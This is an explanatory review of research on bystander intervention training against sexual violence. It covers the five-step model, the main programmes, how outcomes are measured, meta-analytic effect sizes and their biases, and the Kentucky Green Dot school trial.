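# Bystander intervention training: whether it makes people act, and whether it could prepare AI researchers to act on warning signs

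## What bystander training is and how its effects are measured

Bystander training teaches people to recognise a dangerous situation involving others and do something about it. A bystander is someone who witnesses the situation but is neither its victim nor its cause, and an intervention is anything the bystander does to stop or reduce the harm, from making a distracting remark to filing a report. The best-known programmes deal with sexual violence among students, and a 2013 US law requires colleges in federal student-aid programmes to offer such training to newcomers.

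In one scene that the programmes rehearse, a group of people at a party is leading a very drunk student upstairs. *Rape Prevention Through Bystander Education* (Banyard, Plante and Moynihan, 2005) includes it among the exercises used at the University of New Hampshire. Stepping in is difficult because nobody has committed a crime yet, and the people with her may be friends who are putting her to bed. There may also be thirty others downstairs, any of whom could ask where she is going.

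Prevention programmes used to address men as possible perpetrators and women as possible victims, and many listeners of both sexes took offence or stopped listening. Bystander programmes address everyone as a possible ally. Burn (2009) also gives a practical argument for this approach in *A Situational Model of Sexual Assault Prevention through Bystander Intervention*: a small number of repeat offenders commit most sexual assaults, their motives are hard to change, and other people are often around shortly before the assault.

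### Five steps between seeing and acting

Most curricula build on a model that the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley drew from their experiments of 1968 to 1970 on why witnesses fail to help in emergencies. In this model, a bystander has to complete five steps to help: notice what is happening, see it as a problem, take responsibility, know what to do, and act.

Guests at a party often miss warning signs because the music is loud and they are drinking and busy with their own evening. Burn asked 378 women and 210 men at a Californian university how much various obstacles to intervening applied to them. The largest were not noticing and not knowing what to do.

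Suppose a guest notices the scene on the stairs but can't tell whether it is a problem. She looks at the other guests, who seem relaxed, so she relaxes too. But they may be just as unsure and may be taking their cue from her. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which each person is privately uneasy but takes the others' outward calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. It can happen even when nobody is callous. Trainers try to counter it by teaching the warning signs, such as heavy drunkenness or someone steering a person away from her friends, and by pointing out that other people's inaction is poor evidence of safety.

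Diffusion of responsibility affects people who have already concluded that something is wrong. They feel less obliged to act when others, such as the person's friends or the party's host, could act too. One statement in Burn's questionnaire describes a stranger at risk and continues, "I would leave it up to his/her friends to intervene." The presence of others can therefore make people both less likely to recognize danger and less likely to feel responsible for acting on it. Burn suggests that party hosts and designated drivers treat keeping watch as part of their role, which would also make clear who is responsible. Blaming the person at risk can also weaken bystanders' sense of responsibility. Men agreed more than women that they would be less likely to step in for someone who dressed or behaved provocatively.

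A guest who accepts the responsibility may still not know what to say. Even if she does, she may hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that fear grows with the size of the audience.

In Burn's data, the model's five barriers together accounted for 19 per cent of the differences in how much women said they intervened, and 26 per cent for men. Those are respectable figures for a short questionnaire, but students reported their barriers and their interventions at the same sitting, so those who like to think of themselves as helpful would report few barriers and many interventions. When Burn entered all the barriers together, only reluctance to take responsibility made a separate contribution for both sexes. *What Do We Know About Proximal Factors Influencing Bystander Intervention?* (2026) describes the model as one of the most widely used, and reports the criticism that it suits situations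 among friends and acquaintances less well, because relationships can hold people back. It also notes that theorists have done little to account for the bystander's own drunkenness.

### What happens in the sessions

Mentors in Violence Prevention is one of the earliest of these programmes. The American educator Jackson Katz devised it at Northeastern University in Boston in the early 1990s, at first for male college athletes. According to *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019), Katz wanted the athletes to question an idea of manhood that equates strength with dominance over women, and argued that men who keep quiet about other men's abuse consent to it. Trainers use a "playbook" of realistic scenes, including sexist remarks and violence, and the group discusses what a teammate or friend could do in each.

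The New Hampshire team, Victoria Banyard, Elizabethe Plante and Mary Moynihan, developed the programme now known as Bringing in the Bystander in the early 2000s. Their 2005 report describes it closely. Two students, a man and a woman, lead a single-sex group through three sessions of 90 minutes:

- In the opening session participants define a bystander and then, in groups of four or five, tell each other about times when they did or did not step in. They also imagine that someone is raping the woman closest to them while witnesses look on and do nothing.
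- The middle session covers the law, local figures and the effects on victims. Participants arrange behaviour along a line that runs from sexual jokes to rape and suggest how a bystander might calm things down at each point.
- In the last session they act out scenes, including the one on the stairs, weigh up the risks, and sign a pledge to intervene.

The team also wrote a single 90-minute version, which sets aside thirty minutes for scenes and asks participants to prepare a plan for a situation they are likely to face. Both groups returned two months later for a half-hour refresher. Leaders are instructed to put the bystander's own safety first and to tell participants that they are responsible for intervening but not for the outcome. The instructions also include a warning that men tend to intervene without thinking about their safety, whereas women, who are more aware of the danger, often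 do not intervene at all.

Dorothy Edwards devised Green Dot at the University of Kentucky in the mid-2000s. It combines a motivational speech with longer in-person training, ideally for students with influence among their peers. *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students* (Couto, 2025) reports that more than 500 US universities have adopted it.

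Online programmes have no group sessions. TakeCARE, which psychologists at Southern Methodist University in Texas produced in the 2010s, is a video with acted scenes in which friends are at risk and bystanders find ways to help. RealConsent, also from the 2010s, is a series of web modules for male students by Laura Salazar of Georgia State University and colleagues. Researchers have since adapted it for universities in Vietnam. Online programmes take less staff time than group sessions, but participants don't practise saying the words aloud to another person.

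These programmes mostly teach the same kinds of action, which *A Scoping Review of Bystander-Based Sexual Violence Prevention Training for College Students* (DeFazio, Moyers-Kinsella and colleagues, 2024) lists as direct intervention, distraction and delegation. On the stairs, a bystander could intervene directly by using a line that Burn suggests: "Sorry, she's too intoxicated to provide consent." To distract, they could ask the student to come and help look for a lost phone. To delegate, they could fetch the host, her friends or the police. Distraction has an advantage in an ambiguous case because it causes almost no trouble if the group turns out to be harmless.

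Few students get as much training as the three-session version provides. Tassinari, Padoin and colleagues (2026), in *Bystander training to prevent gender-based violence against female university students*, found 41 different programmes in 46 studies, 35 of them American. Group sessions lasted one to eight hours, usually on a single occasion, and videos and presentations lasted 24 to 90 minutes. Only four studies described any teaching about the risks of intervening and the obstacles to it. So although the five steps shape many curricula, participants may hear little about the two crowd effects the model is known for.

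### The chain of outcomes

A programme could succeed in several ways, and researchers measure different ones. Designers hope that each outcome will lead to the next.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers to factual questions, for example about consent | Whether the student would recognise the situation at a party |
| Attitudes | Agreement with myths about rape, sympathy for victims | Whether opinions affect conduct |
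| Bystander efficacy | Confidence in one's ability to intervene | Whether the confidence is justified |
| Intention to intervene | Stated likelihood of acting in a described situation | Whether the student would notice it, and act under pressure |
| Reported action | What students say they have done | Honesty, memory, and whether they had any occasion to act |
| Observed action | What people do in a staged situation | Whether they would do it outside a study |
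| Harm | Assaults that people report committing or suffering, or that authorities record | Which part of the programme, if any, made the difference |

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. To measure efficacy, Burn asked students to suppose they accepted responsibility and then rate their agreement with the statement "I am not sure I would know how to intervene." Strong agreement means low efficacy. She also asked men whether they agreed that "I will interfere with another guy's 'action'" if it might prevent an assault. Burn counted this item as a measure of behaviour, although it measures intention.

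To measure reported action, Couto asked 195 students whether they agreed with the statement "I have warned someone if I saw a drug being slipped into their drink." About 48 per cent did. Some probably read the "if" as a hypothetical and meant that they would give a warning, since it is hard to believe that nearly half had seen a drink being drugged. It is just as possible that some students who would give a warning disagreed because they had never seen this happen. When Couto asked whether most of their friends would give such a warning, 98 per cent said yes.

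Totals from long lists of actions are also hard to interpret, because the acts differ greatly in risk. Banyard and colleagues listed 51 helpful acts and used them in two questionnaires, one on students' attitudes towards the acts and one on which acts they had done. The paper *When can I help?* places such acts on a continuum from support after an assault, through high- and low-risk situations beforehand, to general prevention efforts. A higher total may mean that students have confronted more aggressors or that they have reminded more friends to be careful. Anticipating flattering answers, Banyard and colleagues also included a 33-item scale for identifying people who habitually present themselves in a good light.

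DeFazio and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of bystander training for fraternity and sorority members. Nine used the Bystander Efficacy Scale, and only four used the Bystander Behavior Scale. In six of the 18 studies, the first and last questionnaires were a day apart. Students can become more confident in a day, but they are unlikely to encounter a situation that calls for intervening in that time.

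Researchers can avoid relying on self-report by observing people directly, though this is expensive. In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (2025), researchers staged a party in a studio, included signs of a possible sexual assault among the entertainment, and coded from video what each guest did. The lowest code, 0, was for guests who saw nothing, and guests who noticed and took direct action scored 5. This coding separates people who failed to notice from people who noticed and held back, whereas "I did not intervene" on a form could mean either.

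The last link, harm, matters most and is the hardest to measure. Many trials ask participants whether they themselves have committed an assault. The reasoning, as Kettrey and colleagues explain it, is that men who feel treated as allies may take the message in and become less likely to offend. This is reasonable to test, but it doesn't measure whether bystanders prevent assaults. If a trained student stops a stranger from committing an assault, the student's own answers stay the same. To detect that effect, researchers have to count harm across the whole community in which the trained people live.

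### Random assignment and effect sizes

Students who volunteer for bystander training are probably more helpful than average already, so if they later report more interventions than other students, the training may not be the cause. Randomisation avoids this problem by assigning students to groups by chance. In the New Hampshire study, a recruiter rolled a die to place each student in the three-session group, the one-session group or a control group that received no training. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in courage, drinking habits and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure.

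Assigning students to groups by rolling a die makes the groups similar only if students stay in them. Some of the men withdrew after assignment because the session times did not suit them, and the control group ended up with 45 men, compared with 60 in each trained group. Of the 389 students who filled in the first questionnaire, 301 returned at two months. If the students who leave differ from those who remain, the groups become less similar.

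A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole schools or units instead of individuals. This suits bystander training because its effects should spread: trained pupils talk to untrained ones, and a school where people speak up may be safer for everybody in it. It also allows researchers to count harm among all the pupils. The drawback is that pupils in one school resemble each other, so each additional pupil adds less information than an unrelated person would. Statisticians express the loss as a factor of

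$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of pupils per school and $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that lies between schools. Take twenty schools of 500 pupils with $\rho$ at only 0.01. The factor is about 6, and the 10,000 pupils carry roughly as much information as 1,700 individuals assigned one by one.

Finally, studies use different questionnaires with different scales, and reviewers need a common unit to combine them. Kettrey and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, a standardised effect size:

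$$g=\left(1-\frac{3}{4N-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{trained}}-\bar{x}_{\text{untrained}}}{s}$$

The fraction on the right is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, $s$, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. The bracket corrects for studies with few participants, and $N$ is the total number of people. With a hundred participants, the correction changes the result by less than one per cent. If trained students average 75 points on an efficacy scale, untrained students average 70, and the standard deviation is 20, then *g* is about 0.25.

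By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.2 means that the average trained person scores higher than 58 per cent of untrained people, compared with 50 per cent if the training had no effect. At 0.5, it is 69 per cent. Reviewers normally add a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible. If that range includes zero, the training may have had no effect. The importance of a given *g* also depends on the outcome measured. A *g* of 0.5 for confidence, measured on the day of the session, may matter less to someone who needs help than a *g* of 0.1 for interventions that people actually carried out.

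## Trials that asked trained students whether they had intervened

Most trials of bystander training end with a questionnaire asking students what they have done since the training. In 2019, Kettrey and colleagues combined the better trials in a meta-analysis for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social programmes. They converted each study's result into a *g* and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies.

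*Bystander Interventions to Prevent Sexual Assault* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) gives policy advice to the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity concerned with youth violence. It relies mainly on this review, so its agreement with the review is not independent support.

### A small effect in the first months

The reviewers searched until June 2017, found 797 reports and kept 27 studies. Twenty-one of these assigned the training randomly, twelve to individuals and nine to whole groups, such as schools. The other six compared groups formed in other ways, and the reviewers accepted them only if the researchers had checked how similar the groups were before the training. The comparison groups received no bystander training, although in nine studies they received something else, such as material on study skills. Twenty-two studies took place at colleges and five in secondary schools,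 and all but two were American.

Thirteen studies asked students what they had done, all using some form of the Bystander Behavior Scale, which lists acts such as walking home a friend who has drunk too much at a party. Eleven asked between one and four months after the training, and their average effect was 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.36). The average trained student reported more intervention than about 61 per cent of untrained students.

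Kettrey and colleagues also translated the figure into acts. In one trial of the TakeCARE video, students averaged about 28 points before the training on a scale that ran to 49 and covered the past month. An effect of 0.27 would raise that average to about 33, which the reviewers describe as roughly five more acts of intervention in a month. But if points are acts, the average student had already intervened 28 times in a month before any training, so most of the acts on the list must be small favours to friends, and the extra five probably are too. Such an increase may still be worth having, but we can learn little from it about the student on the stairs with a group of people around her.

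The nine randomised studies gave an average of 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33), and the two non-randomised studies gave 0.43. Some of the gap may come from more helpful students choosing the training, but with only two non-randomised studies it could also be chance. The randomised average is the better estimate of the training's effect.

The eleven results were unusually alike. The reviewers estimated that only about 2 per cent of the variation between them reflected real differences between studies, and the rest was chance. Trials that assign whole schools need a wider margin of error, and the reviewers may have widened it too much. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of the clustering factor, $1+(m-1)\rho$, but the review describes multiplying it by the factor itself. If the reviewers did this, they gave the school trials too little weight and made the studies look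 more alike than they were. This mistake would make the review too cautious, if anything.

The reviewers also found no kind of student or programme for which training worked significantly better. They compared younger and older students, schools and colleges, groups with more and fewer men, single-sex and mixed sessions, and programmes that did or did not present assault as something men do to women. With eleven studies, only a large difference was likely to show up, and the reviewers call the comparisons preliminary.

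### Whether the effect lasts

Six months to a year after the training, four studies asked students about their interventions. The average effect was 0.12, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.32. One sentence in the review describes this as a significant benefit, but the interval includes zero, and elsewhere the review calls the result non-significant. For the three randomised trials alone, the review gives an effect of 0.20 with the same interval. An interval of this type should be centred on its estimate, but the midpoint here is 0.12, so the interval was probably copied from the pooled result.

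Kettrey and colleagues conclude that the effect on behaviour diminishes by six months and suggest booster sessions before then. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for fading is weak. Of the thirteen studies, eleven measured behaviour early and four measured it late, so only two can have done both. The comparison is therefore mostly between different programmes with different students. The interval for the later effect also reaches 0.32, above the earlier average of 0.27, so the data fit a complete fade and no fade about equally well. The evidence for fading is slightly better for intention to intervene, where the average effect was 0.41 at one to four months and 0.23 at six to twelve, still clearly above zero.

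American colleges have to train new students, who stay for several years, but the trials support an effect for about the first term. The review provides no evidence that a booster session restores the effect, because no analysis compared students with and without one.

### Why other reviews give other figures

Jennifer Katz (not Jackson Katz, who devised Mentors in Violence Prevention) and a co-author named Moore published an earlier meta-analysis in 2013, covering studies of college programmes up to 2011. According to Kettrey and colleagues, it found moderate effects on bystander efficacy and intention to intervene, a small but significant effect on reported intervention, and no effect on whether participants committed assaults. The Campbell review found the same pattern in more and better studies. Katz and Moore had also found larger effects among younger students and in groups with more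 men, but the Campbell review found neither.

*Preventing Sexual Violence* (Porat, Gantman and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of programmes. It reviews about 300 evaluations, published from the mid-1980s to 2018, of every sort of programme meant to prevent sexual violence, including lectures on consent, school courses on dating, and films intended to make men sympathise with victims. Almost a third of the evaluations concerned bystander programmes. Of these, 22 measured whether participants intervened more, and the average effect was 0.15.

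That is not much more than half of the Campbell figure, but the two are compatible. The standard error that Porat's team gives implies an interval from about 0.04 to 0.26, which overlaps the Campbell interval. Several choices push the estimates apart:

- The Campbell reviewers gave separate averages for early and late follow-ups, and 0.27 is the early one. Porat's team gave a single figure for all 22 studies, and any mixture of early and late results would tend to fall below 0.27.
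- The Campbell review took only school and college students and excluded comparisons with poorly matched groups. Porat's team accepted any study with a control group, in any setting, including workplaces.
- The two teams also calculated differently. Porat's divided each difference by the spread of scores in the control group alone, and Kettrey's pulled in the most extreme results before averaging.

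Only the first of these reasons points in a predictable direction. Neither review is obviously the right one, so a fair summary is that trained students report intervening more than untrained students over the first months, by about 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations.

Porat's team is better known for finding that programmes of all kinds changed ideas (attitudes, beliefs and knowledge) much more than behaviour, with average effects of 0.37 and 0.07. The journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, announced the findings under the title *Programs to Prevent Sexual Violence Show No Evidence of Curbing Assaults*. In a comment printed with the paper, Elise Lopez and Mary Koss of the University of Arizona called the findings a "damning wake-up call". They urged researchers and policymakers to rethink the assumptions behind prevention, and proposed that schools teach practical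 skills for consensual sex.

The figure of 0.07 is an average over four very different outcomes, and most of the studies it covers did not measure bystander behaviour. Fifty-three measured whether participants committed assaults (an effect of 0.03) and forty whether they suffered them (0.05). Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Twenty-three measured bystander behaviour (0.13), and nine measured whether people joined prevention activities (0.24). The "wake-up call" is therefore mainly about assaults. The critics and the Campbell reviewers both found a small increase in how much trained bystanders report intervening.

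Bystander programmes did no better than the rest on assaults. Twenty of them measured whether participants committed or suffered violence, and the average effects were 0.02 for committing it and −0.01 for suffering it. The Campbell review had found the same from only six studies that asked about committing assaults, with an average effect of 0.10 after six months to a year (interval −0.10 to 0.30). These results don't support the hope that treating men as allies would make them less likely to offend. They cover only violence that participants committed or suffered, so they don't show whether trained bystanders protect other people.

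### Changing minds and changing conduct

If the five-step model is right, training should improve the four steps before action, and more intervention should follow. The Campbell review has results we can use to check each step. In the table, positive numbers favour the trained students, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Outcome | Up to 2 weeks after | 1 to 4 months after | 6 to 12 months after |
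|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.19) | No clear effect; one study |
| Seeing a problem | 0.57 (0.08 to 1.05) | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.55) | 1.56 (1.25 to 1.87); one study |
| Taking responsibility | 0.29 (−0.53 to 1.11) | 0.32 (0.04 to 0.61) | No study |
| Knowing what to do | 0.54 (−0.09 to 1.17) | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.83); one study | No study |
| Bystander efficacy | 0.45 (0.25 to 0.65) | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.68) | 0.13 (−0.14 to 0.40); one study |
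| Intention to intervene | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.52) | 0.41 (0.15 to 0.68) | 0.23 (0.03 to 0.43) |
| Reported intervention | No study | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.32) |

Confidence and the ability to classify a described scene improved, but noticing did not, which fits poorly with the model because noticing is its first step. *Effects of bystander sexual assault prevention programs on promoting intervention skills* (Kettrey and Marx, 2020), by two of the reviewers, re-examined the question with 19 studies and 7,920 participants. It used a statistical method that can handle several related measurements from one study, which the first review had not used because its samples were too small. This time only the ability to see a situation as a problem improved significantly. Noticing, taking responsibility and knowing what to do did not improve significantly, although reported intervention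 again rose. Kettrey and Marx concluded that the proposed link between the skills and the behaviour was uncertain.

The measurements may be at fault here rather than the model. One question about noticing, written by Burn, asks students whether they would probably be too busy at a party to be aware of someone at risk. People cannot easily report what they fail to notice, so a programme could make students more attentive without changing their answers. Only a few studies measured noticing. When few studies are pooled, a single one can also shift the average considerably. The average for intention straight after training is 0.17, but it rises to 0.32, clearly above zero, without one study that had a strongly negative result.

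The New Hampshire comparison of one session with three, which Banyard, Moynihan and Plante published in a journal in 2007, adds to the doubt. Students who attended three sessions learned more than those who attended one. Two months later, the effect size for seeing a situation as a problem was 0.46 for students with one session and 1.07 for those with three. The average student scored higher than 68 per cent of untrained students after one session and 86 per cent after three.

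Reported intervention did not follow the same pattern. Kettrey and colleagues used the one-session group in their main calculation, then repeated it with the three-session group instead. The average for the randomised trials fell from 0.23 to 0.20. Since nothing else in the calculation changed, the students with three sessions must have shown a smaller gain in reported intervention than those with one. The difference may well be noise, so it does not show that extra sessions do harm. But if learning more led students to act more, the three-session group, which learned twice as much, should have shown the larger gain.

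Salazar's 2014 trial of RealConsent, the web programme for male students, found a different mismatch, between recognising when to intervene and feeling able to do it. Six months after the training, the men scored far higher than the control group on recognising situations that call for intervention. The effect was 1.56, which would put the average trained man above 94 per cent of the untrained. They also had more sympathy for victims (0.68) and agreed less with excuses for date rape (0.91). Their confidence in their ability to intervene had hardly changed (0.13, with an interval that includes zero). Effects above 1 are rare in this field, and when a programme spends hours explaining which situations call for action, a questionnaire on the same point may partly measure how well students remember the lesson.

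Porat's team took the 62 evaluations that had measured both ideas and behaviour and tested whether the programmes that changed ideas most also changed behaviour most. The correlation was 0.14, which means that changes in ideas account for about 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour between studies. The team concludes that changing ideas has "little to no relationship" with reducing violence.

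The correlation supports a slightly weaker claim for bystanders. With 62 studies, the result is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.12 and 0.37. Each study also measures its effects with error, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Most of the effects on behaviour were close to zero, which leaves little variation to explain. The behaviour was often committing or suffering assault, which a change of opinion affects only indirectly. Still, the correlation rules out the assumption that a programme has worked once its participants give better answers about rape myths.

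Ana Gantman, one of the authors, concludes in Social Science Space's *Sixth Edition of ‘The Evidence’* (2024) that changing perceptions still matters but is the wrong way to lower the rate of assaults. Lopez told the same newsletter that finding a fundamental flaw frees researchers to build something new. If Gantman is right, an evaluator who wants to know whether people will act has to measure action rather than infer it from improved knowledge or confidence.

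### Newer trials

Both large reviews include studies only up to 2017 or 2018. A later randomised trial, *Impacts of GlobalConsent, a Web-Based Social Norms Edutainment Program*, recruited 793 university men in Vietnam to test this adaptation of RealConsent. The comparison group used another programme, designed to occupy them without teaching the same things. By the end of the trial, the men who had used GlobalConsent had higher odds than the comparison group of reporting any helpful bystander act, and lower odds of reporting sexually violent behaviour of their own. The second result goes against the averages in both reviews. This may be partly because the programme addresses only men and was written to change their own conduct as well as how they act as bystanders, but the result still depends on what the men chose to disclose.

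Er and Buzlu (2026), in *Breaking the Silence*, tested a programme in Istanbul against dating violence, which they wrote for Turkish students. It has five small-group workshops, including one on online abuse and one on how bystanders can look after themselves, and is much longer than the usual American session. They randomly assigned 83 second-year nursing students, four fifths of them women, to the workshops or a control group. The trained students gained in efficacy, in intention to help friends and strangers, and in reported bystander behaviour.

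The gain in behaviour came from what Er and Buzlu call proactive acts. Efficacy and intention had fallen by the follow-up but were still above their starting levels. This is better evidence of fading than a comparison between different studies, because the same students answered each time. Data collection ran from December 2024 to March 2025, so the trial does not show whether the gains lasted half a year. Er and Buzlu's summary gives significance levels but no effect sizes, so it does not show how large the changes were. Each group had about forty students, all from one faculty, so untrained students could have heard about the workshops from trained ones.

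In the Istanbul trial, as in the older American ones, the people who designed the programme tested it, the students reported on themselves, and the follow-up was short.

### How much the answers are worth

Kettrey and colleagues used a standard checklist to judge the risk of bias in the 21 randomised studies. One item covers whether the person who assesses the outcome knows who received the training. When students report their own conduct, they are the assessors, and they know whether they were trained. The reviewers therefore rated 20 of the 21 studies at high risk of bias on this item.

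Training could raise the number of interventions students report without changing what they do. After an hour or more of being taught that good people step in, some students will want to look good or please the instructors. Others may answer honestly but recall more interventions because they now count things they previously thought of as ordinary, such as seeing a drunk friend home. Using a control group that learns study skills does not solve this, since that lesson does not reveal which answers about parties the researchers hope for.

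Self-reports can also hide a real benefit. Porat and her co-authors point out, in an account from the Association for Psychological Science, that people differ in whether they label an experience as violence. A programme that teaches what counts as assault may lead participants to report incidents they would otherwise have left out. Reported assaults could then stay level while actual assaults fell. One of Porat's co-authors has said he thinks the measures of ideas are inflated and the measures of behaviour are mostly noisy. Nobody knows how large either error is, because few studies compare self-reports with an independent record.

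Counts of intervention have a further weakness, which would remain even if every student were honest. The number that a student reports is roughly

$$\text{occasions met}\times\text{share recognised}\times\text{share acted on}\times\text{share remembered}$$

The number of times a student intervenes does not show whether training made her more willing to act. Suppose that before training she meets ten risky situations in a term, recognises four and acts in two. After training she recognises six of the ten and acts in three. Her total has risen by half, but she still acts in only half of the situations she recognises. Now suppose that training also makes her avoid the wildest parties, so that she meets only six situations, recognises four and acts in three. Her total is again three, but she is now much more willing to act, because she does so in three-quarters of the situations she recognises.

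Defenders of the trials have some good answers to this. Because students were assigned at random, the trained and untrained groups should on average go to equally risky parties, at least at the start. If training then makes people recognise more risky situations, that is part of its purpose. The questions are also about concrete acts, which leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether someone "intervened". Finally, trained students reported more interventions, but they did not report noticing more or committing fewer assaults. Students who only wanted to please would probably have improved on every measure.

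That last reply is weaker for assaults than for noticing. Few participants admit to an assault, so the number cannot fall much, whereas they can easily claim to have helped a friend once more. The reviewers could not test this by comparing studies with and without self-report, because every study in the calculation relied on it.

The second large problem is that many evaluators had ties to the programmes they tested. The reviewers rated 17 of the 21 randomised studies (81 per cent) at high risk of "other sources of bias", usually because the evaluators had designed the programme or worked closely with those who had. Even honest evaluators in this position can choose the measure that best fits the curriculum, train the leaders better than an ordinary college would, and be slower to publish a failure. A 2018 meta-analysis of campus programmes by Jouriles and colleagues has similar ties, as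 its authors include researchers who ran the TakeCARE trials and Victoria Banyard, who helped to create Bringing in the Bystander. Kettrey and colleagues present their findings as evidence that legally mandated campus programmes are effective, but a college that buys a short video for its orientation week is not repeating what a motivated research team did.

Missing data also put seven of the 21 randomised studies at high risk of bias, either because more students dropped out of one group than the other or because the researchers filled the gaps in a doubtful way. These studies tended to report larger effects on intervention, by about 0.20, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. One would expect this if the students who liked the programme were the ones who answered the last questionnaire. However, studies that did not explain how they had randomised reported smaller effects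 than those that randomised well, by 0.21, so poor randomisation does not seem to have produced the positive average.

Finally, researchers may not have published unfavourable results. Reviewers look for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and a gap where the small unfavourable ones should be suggests that they went unpublished. In the Campbell plot for reported intervention, no study showed a harmful effect, which the reviewers took as a possible warning, but two further checks did not confirm it. A formal test for a lopsided plot was not significant (*p* = 0.56). A procedure that estimates which studies are missing and adds them back changed the average from 0.27 to 0.28, so the one study it added was on the favourable side. Porat's team also found no meaningful sign of publication bias in their larger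 collection.

With as few as eleven studies, such tests often miss a real gap. One unpublished study in the review, a master's thesis from 2015, found that students had less sympathy for victims straight after a bystander programme (−0.44) and leaned towards worse attitudes on gender (−0.41), though the second result could be chance. The thesis did not measure intervention, so it has no bearing on the 0.27, but it shows that some unfavourable results stay out of journals.

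The Campbell review judged a large trial of Green Dot in high schools sound enough to include, but left it out of every calculation. The trial surveyed entire schools over several years, so the pupils who answered changed from one year to the next and some had never received the training. The reviewers could not convert its results into an effect on individuals. However, a survey of entire schools can pick up a drop in assaults that results from other people intervening.

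## School-wide trials that counted violence

The Green Dot trial that Kettrey and colleagues left out of their averages ran in Kentucky high schools from 2010 to 2014. The researchers surveyed every pupil they could, trained or untrained, and added up the violence in each school, so any assault that a bystander prevented would lower the total.

### How the Kentucky trial worked

*RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial built around Kentucky's 13 regions, each with its own rape crisis centre. Forty-six schools agreed to be randomly assigned either to get the Green Dot bystander programme or to go without it during the trial. The researchers excluded ten because they were too small. Each centre then chose two similar schools from the rest, and a random draw assigned one school in each pair to Green Dot. The 13 comparison schools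 had no bystander programme until the trial ended, when they could have Green Dot free.

Educators from the centres taught the programme after a four-day course with Dorothy Edwards, who had adapted her college curriculum for younger pupils. It had two stages:

1. From autumn 2010, educators gave a 50-minute talk to each Green Dot school. They explained "red dots", meaning behaviour that may lead to violence, and "green dots", meaning things a bystander can do to make it less likely.
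2. From spring 2011, they gave about five hours of training to smaller groups, averaging 32 pupils. School staff helped to pick opinion leaders, pupils whom others respected or copied, and spare places went to anyone interested.

The second stage relies on research into how new habits spread. According to this research, training 12 to 15 per cent of a school's pupils should be enough, because the rest will pick up the behaviour from them.

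In the first year, 58 per cent of pupils in Green Dot schools remembered hearing a talk, and by the fourth year 47 per cent did. The share with the longer training rose from 8 to 13 per cent, or 2,599 pupils in all. The main analysis counted every pupil in a Green Dot school, including those the programme had not reached. This keeps the benefit of random assignment, which a comparison of trained with untrained pupils would lose.

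Pupils filled in an anonymous paper questionnaire each spring, starting before the first talk. It covered the previous twelve months. Three questions were about sexual violence they had committed: pressuring someone into sex, using physical force, and using alcohol or drugs to have sex with someone. Pupils ticked a range, such as "3–5 times". The researchers counted the lowest number in the range and added up the events for each school.

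Pupils completed 89,707 questionnaires over the five surveys. Coker and colleagues give this as the number of students, but many must have answered in several years. The researchers discarded about 9,400 questionnaires with missing answers and about 6,500 with contradictory ones, such as those from pupils who reported having children but never having had sex. That left 73,795, or roughly 570 per school per year.

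### Four years of results

The table shows sexual violence that pupils said they had committed. The last column compares the share of pupils who reported any such act. A ratio below 1 favours Green Dot, and brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Survey | Events per Green Dot school | Events per comparison school | Difference | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the programme | – | – | – | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.09) |
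| Year 1 (2011) | 300 | 211 | +89 (7 to 172) | 1.12 (0.96 to 1.30) |
| Year 2 (2012) | 292 | 269 | +23 (−61 to 107) | 0.94 (0.81 to 1.10) |
| Year 3 (2013) | 161 | 281 | −120 (−213 to −27) | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Year 4 (2014) | 157 | 245 | −88 (−163 to −13) | 0.79 (0.67 to 0.94) |

In the fourth year, 5.0 per cent of pupils in Green Dot schools reported committing sexual violence, against 6.3 per cent in comparison schools. Harassment, stalking and dating violence followed a similar pattern, with no benefit at first, a clear drop in year 3 and a smaller one in year 4. The share of pupils who reported suffering sexual violence was also lower, by 13 per cent in year 3 and 12 per cent in year 4, though the confidence interval for year 4 reaches 1.00, which would mean no difference.

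Coker and colleagues had expected a delay before violence fell. The 2011 survey asked about the past twelve months, and about half of that period came before the first talk. Training for opinion leaders had only just begun, and it did not reach 12 per cent of pupils until year 3. The leaders then had to change their conduct, and other pupils had to notice and follow, before the school's total could fall.

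In the first year, Green Dot schools reported 89 more events than comparison schools, and the interval excludes zero. A delay in the programme's effect would explain a difference of zero, but not an increase. Bush, Coker and colleagues (2019), in *Do Violence Acceptance and Bystander Actions Explain the Effects of Green Dot*, suggest that the talks made pupils better at recognising violence. This is plausible, since a boy who has just learned that sex with a very drunk girl can be assault may tick a box that he would have left blank. But if a 50-minute talk can raise the count without changing conduct, longer exposure to the programme could also lower it that way, because pupils learn which answers the school disapproves of.

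The early excess also affects the headline result, because the statistical test behind it (*p* = 0.0003) checks whether the gap between the two groups of schools changed over the four years. A swing from +89 to −120 is a larger change than a move from zero to −120. Over all four years, the average Green Dot school reported about 96 fewer events than the average comparison school, compared with 208 fewer over the last two years alone. The last two years better test the programme as its designers meant it to work, but a school that adopts it would experience all four.

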